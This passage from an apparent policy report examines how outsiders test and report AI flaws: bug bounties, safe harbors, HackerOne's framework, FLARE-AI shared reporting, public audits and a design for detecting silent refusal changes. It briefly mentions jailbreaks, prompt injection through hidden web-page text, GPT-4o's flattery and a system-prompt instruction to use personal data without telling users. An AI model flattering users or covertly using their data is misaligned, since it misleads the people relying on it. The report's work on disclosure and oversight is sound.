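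Those reasons make sense for a security team, whose job is to keep intruders out, but less sense for the public, because most of the 320 incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies concerned content safety. The incidents came from a database that relies partly on journalists and users, so it probably overrepresents visible harms. Even so, the companies' bounties seem to focus on different problems from those people report in public.

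The 17 cases compared earlier show the same gap. Only the Sydney prompt, Claude's "soul document" and WhatsApp's notes resemble anything in OpenAI's three categories, and all would count as leaks of company information. The flattery, the hidden limits on Fable 5 and Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump would not have fitted any category.

### Speed and safety against control

Bounties have advantages for dangerous findings. Posting a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone use it, while a private report lets the company respond first. Invited testers can also examine a safeguard before its release, which public probers can't do. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its public bounty within three business days, whether or not the finder is well known. Piao and colleagues report that 65% of policies that mention AI include some commitment about response times,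 compared with 31% of those that don't mention it.

An acknowledgement confirms only that the company received the report. If the finder agrees to stay quiet, there is no press attention to make the company act quickly, and the finder has to rely on its good faith.

Delaying publication does the most damage when a finding is urgent but safe to publish. Under OpenAI's security bounty rules, as copied in BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, testers must keep details confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, typically within 90 days. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions, so the same wait may apply. If the users who noticed GPT-4o's flattery on 25 April 2025 had waited 90 days, they would have published in late July, almost three months after OpenAI restored the old model. Their posts revealed no dangerous technique and warned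 people who were relying on the chatbot's advice that week.

Control over the questions is the more serious problem, because it can distort what the public believes about safety. Anthropic reduced its rewards for jailbreaks that got fewer questions answered and raised them for universal ones. That is reasonable if universal jailbreaks are the greatest danger, but it steers testers away from a narrow jailbreak that gives excellent help with one weapon. A later report of "no universal jailbreaks" then covers only the kind of jailbreak Anthropic paid testers to look for. To its credit, Anthropic published the hours, the partial successes and the footnote about outside experts, so readers can see these limits. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement prevents its biology testers from sharing the same information.

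Bounties therefore work well for reporting hijacked agents, exposed accounts and dangerous jailbreaks, where the company wants to fix the flaw and early publication could hurt people. They are poorly suited to disputes about a company's own decisions, because the company can't be expected to pay for evidence against a policy it chose, and secrecy would mostly protect its reputation.

For a case between these extremes, such as a biased filter, a prober can ask the company before submitting whether the confidentiality rules would still apply if it rejected the report. Anthropic's policy restricts what finders may reveal about a "vulnerability" but doesn't specify whether that includes findings the company considers out of scope. A written answer matters because a prober who submits without one could end up with no payment, no fix and a dispute over whether they may publish.

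## How a safe harbor and shared flaw reporting would work

Bug bounties leave the company in control. Safe harbors and shared reporting systems both exist in part. A full safe harbor would protect people who test in good faith even when the company dislikes what they find, and a full shared reporting system would let them send one report to every organisation that needs it.

### A promise about lawsuits and a promise about accounts

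In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people over good-faith research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close their accounts for that research. A researcher with only the legal safe harbor could still lose access to the system.

The legal safe harbor has four parts. The company would:

- make no claim under section 1201, the ban on getting around copyright protections
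- treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws
- waive any terms of service that forbid the research
- make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else takes the researcher to court

The second part probably matters most, because the company that runs the computers can grant the authorization that the hacking law requires. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, but its written permission would make a hacking charge much harder to prove. Permission doesn't protect testers from charges for other crimes, such as generating illegal images. Longpre and colleagues think that protecting tests that risk those charges may take a statute, or at least a policy statement like the Justice Department's.

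Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It also couldn't limit research just because the results might hurt the company. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but they withhold most of the details to protect the people involved. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without giving refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars. Blocks on credit cards and email addresses also make it hard to open a new account.

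In return, researchers would have to stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone and promptly report what they find. They would also have to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The scope would include any flaw in the system, so the safe harbor would protect people who test for bias as well as those who look for security holes.

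### Who decides what counts as good faith

When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such safe harbors offer researchers very little protection, because the company can withdraw it after reading an embarrassing result. Longpre and colleagues therefore consider it essential that the company not decide alone. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

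Companies worry that people will disguise misuse as research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would cover only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. That is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court has time to look at the evidence, but it works less well for decisions about accounts, where a company may have to sort through thousands of cases quickly.

Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts for apparent misuse in a month, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If all 100 researchers appeal, and 5% of the other 9,900 users appeal by falsely claiming to be researchers, 495 of the 595 appeals (83%) are false. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their affiliations, intentions and goals in advance. If 80 of the researchers and 10 of the false claimants had registered before their suspension, 89% of the registered appeals would be genuine,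 and staff could handle those first.

They also suggest letting universities and non-profits approve testers and give them access, in return for taking responsibility for any misuse. Meta has similarly shared data with researchers through the University of Michigan. This arrangement would save companies work, but it favours people with credentials. Reid Southen was an artist, and most of the people who noticed GPT-4o's flattery were ordinary users. Users also can't register an accidental discovery in advance, though they could register after the first surprise and before testing it properly.

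The legal safe harbor avoids this problem because it depends on how people behave, not who they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, takes the same approach. It rejects blanket immunity and would require researchers to show that they had met the conditions. It also notes that companies can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate without waiting for a law.

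### Seven developers in 2024, and since

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024.

| Developer | Safe harbor | Gave reasons for blocking a request | Let users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and "academic model safety research", with an unclear scope | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its own discretion | No | No |
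| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress tests if users reported harmful results, but made no legal promise | No | No |

OpenAI added model safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, so at least one company was open to persuasion. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it drew on the same review of seven companies, so it doesn't show what had changed in the meantime. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since.

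The terms in force at the end of 2026 still generally forbid getting around safeguards and show no general move towards a safe harbor. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson quoted it in January 2026, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A journalist who tests Claude for political bias would struggle to meet that definition.

Companies have instead expanded the programmes in which they choose the testers. OpenAI, for example, vets applicants for its Red Teaming Network and commissions their work, which can take as little as five to ten hours a year. A safe harbor matters most to people outside these programmes, who don't have the company's permission to test.

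### HackerOne's framework

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt. Customers who do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to the framework, lists unintended outputs and safety bypasses among the things people may test, which includes much of what AI companies' terms forbid.

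The guide gives companies less control over judging good faith than Anthropic's and Meta's 2024 policies did. A company can't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. But the guide doesn't name anyone to resolve the dispute, so a company that won't change its position will probably get its way unless the researcher can afford a lawyer.

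Adopting the framework also doesn't change the scope of a company's programme, so a company could promise not to sue over jailbreak research and still pay nothing for it. Neither the announcement nor the guide mentions account bans. An exemption from the terms of service would weaken a company's grounds for closing an account, but a promise to keep the account open would be more reassuring.

HackerOne's framework can't bind prosecutors, and it covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop adopts it for a chatbot built on another firm's model, the shop can authorize tests of its own app and system prompt, but the model's maker has promised nothing. GitHub's bug bounty terms show how to reduce the risk of legal action by a third party. Before GitHub passes any details of a report to a third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not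 to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

HackerOne's announcement and guide don't name any AI developer that has adopted the framework. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programmes. Programmes that opt in display a badge, which probers can check for before testing. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to Johnson's requests for comment.

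### One report for several companies

A tester who is well protected still has to find someone who can fix the flaw. The 2025 proposal *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a way to coordinate reports of flaws that several models share. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present an open-source reporting system that implements much of this proposal. They developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

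A comparison of 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but longer forms didn't always ask for the right information. Developers said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where that person was. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

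Suppose a tester finds that the same hidden text on a web page can hijack assistants from four companies. Now the tester has to find four forms, work out whether each company accepts this kind of flaw, and describe it four times. With FLARE-AI, the tester answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are required. The system produces one machine-readable report, which the tester can send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. A tester who doesn't trust the system to distribute the report can download it and send it to them directly.

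A coordinating body would then take on work that no single company has much reason to do. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports of ordinary software flaws and is one of FLARE-AI's partners. A coordinator could check which other assistants the hijacking flaw affects, contact their makers and agree with them on one publication date. Otherwise, the first company to fix and announce the flaw might expose the other three companies' users.

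Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some of the red teamers tried the form on real flaws they had found. This is good evidence about what reporters and companies want from a form, but only using the system can show whether flaws get fixed sooner.

FLARE-AI also doesn't give reporters much more power over a company. Nine of the 12 existing systems in the comparison have a route to public disclosure, but FLARE-AI doesn't. Five organisations can receive a report privately and all leave it unanswered, so reporters need another source for the right to publish.

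### Leaks and floods of reports

Sharing a report more widely makes a leak more likely. If each recipient of a working jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of ten recipients leaks it is about 18%. A coordinator could reduce this risk by sending everyone a general description and giving the method only to companies whose systems it affects.

Sending a company a sexual image of a child as proof of a flaw can be a crime, yet only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI has added guidance on it.

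Easier reporting will also bring in more bad reports, especially if people submit AI-written drafts almost unchanged, as they often did for Park and colleagues. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 describe real flaws, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Staff will spend 12.5 hours for every real flaw. If an automatic check removes 80% of the bad reports and 10% of the good ones, staff will spend about three hours per real flaw but miss two of them.

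When a user reports that a company changed a model without announcing it, the system should accept dated records of the earlier answers, which the company could compare with its own logs. It should not automatically reject the report when a rerun fails to reproduce those answers, because the user can't rerun the test on the old version.

### Organised public audits

Another way to get better reports is to organise the people who write them. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, a website where ordinary users test an image generator for harmful bias. The site shows the results of two prompts side by side, much like a matched pair, and offers examples of earlier findings. Users then write a structured report, which other users can discuss and verify.

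In an early trial, one participant asked for a picture of an African man and his car. The participant suspected a bias in how the model presented people's belongings, so they repeated the request, setting it first in the United States and then in Africa. Most participants didn't draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to. Organisers who recruit a varied group may therefore also have to ask people to test what they know about.

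Forty-five people then used WeAudit for three weeks to test Stable Diffusion. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry reviewed the results, found the reports useful and could imagine using the system at work. Their response is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any company fixed anything. The study also had no comparison group working without WeAudit, so it can't show how much users would have found anyway.

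Government partners have helped to run larger exercises. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three from late 2024:

- In a US exercise with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 457 people enrolled to test three language models. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel planner and spoilers from a film guide.
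- At a security conference that October, organisers drew testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise. Four companies or developers had volunteered their products.
- A Singapore government agency ran tests for cultural bias in nine countries and their languages.

The US exercises answer the worry about credentials well. Any adult living in the country could enrol in the first, and people qualified for the second by their results. But the organisers chose the tasks, and the companies in the second exercise took part voluntarily. One of the government partners remains unnamed. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for the non-profit that ran the exercises, argue that events like these help the public set the agenda for AI. That seems optimistic, given that the public's task in one exercise was to extract film spoilers. Their account mostly describes how the exercises worked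 and gives few figures on what the testers found.

System prompts need a different kind of audit, because one careful reader can find a bad instruction that thousands of test questions might miss. Lin and colleagues reviewed the prompts of the 88 products they studied in three rounds. A model proposed instructions to examine, trained reviewers checked them, and three experts labelled an instruction harmful only if they all agreed. One such instruction told a product to use personal information in its answers without telling the user.

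The first round used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's own products got the best scores. The human checks make serious bias less likely, and reviewers could add instructions that Claude had missed. Even so, repeating the first round with another company's model would be an easy way to check for bias.

Lin and colleagues had to rely on leaked prompts, so they propose that companies submit the real ones to independent auditors before release. The auditors would keep the text confidential and publicly certify prompts that met a standard. This would settle whether a prompt is genuine. But a company can edit its prompt after certification, so the certificate would need to name a version and expire when the text changes.

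### Connecticut's definition and the White House guidance

Governments could require a safe harbor instead of leaving it to companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for one, saying it would help build evidence about AI's risks, but California's law on advanced AI doesn't include one.

Connecticut's law comes closest. It defines a cyberattack as access that lacks or exceeds authorization and impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. So if a bank hires someone to test its network and the tester uses a chatbot, the chatbot's developer doesn't have to plan to prevent the test.

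The developer can still refuse to help, or close the tester's account. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* explains that a true safe harbor would forbid the developer from treating the authorized test as misuse. The definition offers even less to someone who probes the chatbot itself, because the company under test would have to authorize the probing. A company would give that authorization by adopting HackerOne's framework.

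In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But by mid-November, it was advising federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company that also publishes news, and it attributes the details to an unnamed official, so they need confirmation.

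Nothing in the "safe harbor" that Emergent describes protects outside researchers. A company could pass a user's report of a serious flaw on to the government, receive lenient treatment, and then close the user's account. The guidance might still help users indirectly, if companies become less afraid to admit that an outsider was right. But it is only advice to agencies, and it doesn't stop a company from suing anyone.

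### A worked design for a silent policy change

These measures would do little for a user who discovers that a company has quietly changed what its chatbot will discuss, because the finding isn't a security flaw and the company may have made the change on purpose. A safe harbor could still cover the finding.

Suppose a tenant uses a chatbot for advice on dealing with a landlord. In October, the tenant asks it 200 harmless questions about deposits and repairs and saves the answers. The chatbot declines to answer 20 of the questions. In December, it declines 44 of 200. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 tries. The company hasn't announced anything. The table lists rules the company could adopt for such cases.

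| Term | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Anyone with an account may take part, under a pseudonym if they like, after filing a one-page plan before the follow-up test | People without credentials make many of the discoveries, often by accident |
| Limits | Harmless requests only, from the user's own accounts; up to 1,200 scripted requests per test | Detecting a rise in refusals from 12% to 18% takes about 1,100 |
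| Deadline | The company has seven days to say whether something changed, when, and whether it meant to change it | The finding gives attackers nothing to use, so a 90-day wait would mainly protect the company |
| Publication | After seven days, or at once if people are in danger, the user may publish the questions, answers and counts | The company shouldn't be able to suppress a finding by ignoring it |
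| Appeal | The company reopens a suspended account within three days if a plan is on file; an outside reviewer rules within 14 | The company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith |

The plan states the question, the number of requests and what would count as a change. It makes the result more convincing and lets the reviewer compare the account's activity with what the tenant said they would do. Someone who filed a plan about deposits and then asked for malware would lose protection. A competitor could file a plan too, but 1,200 answers about tenancy would be little help in copying a model.

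Seven days may not be enough for the company to find the cause. In 2025, Anthropic published its full account of Claude's problems 43 days after the first fault. A company could reply that it was still investigating, and the tenant could publish that reply with the results. The company could ask the tenant to remove other people's personal data, but it couldn't object that the results were embarrassing. The rules would therefore have to override terms like Anthropic's clause on reputational harm.

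The appeal matters most if an automated system wrongly flags the tenant's 200 similar questions as an attack and suspends the account. The tenant would quote the plan's reference number and get the account back while the reviewer looked at the case. For the suspension to stand, the company would have to show that the tenant broke one of the limits. A coordinating body could appoint reviewers from universities and consumer organisations, and the company would pay the same fee whoever won.

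The company could still reply, falsely, that nothing had changed. To catch this, the reviewer would need confidential access to the company's record of edits to the system prompt, filters and routing between October and December. The reviewer could then confirm the date of any relevant edit without publishing its text. Companies can already promise not to sue or close accounts, but they have little reason to let an outsider inspect their records, so this access would probably require a law.
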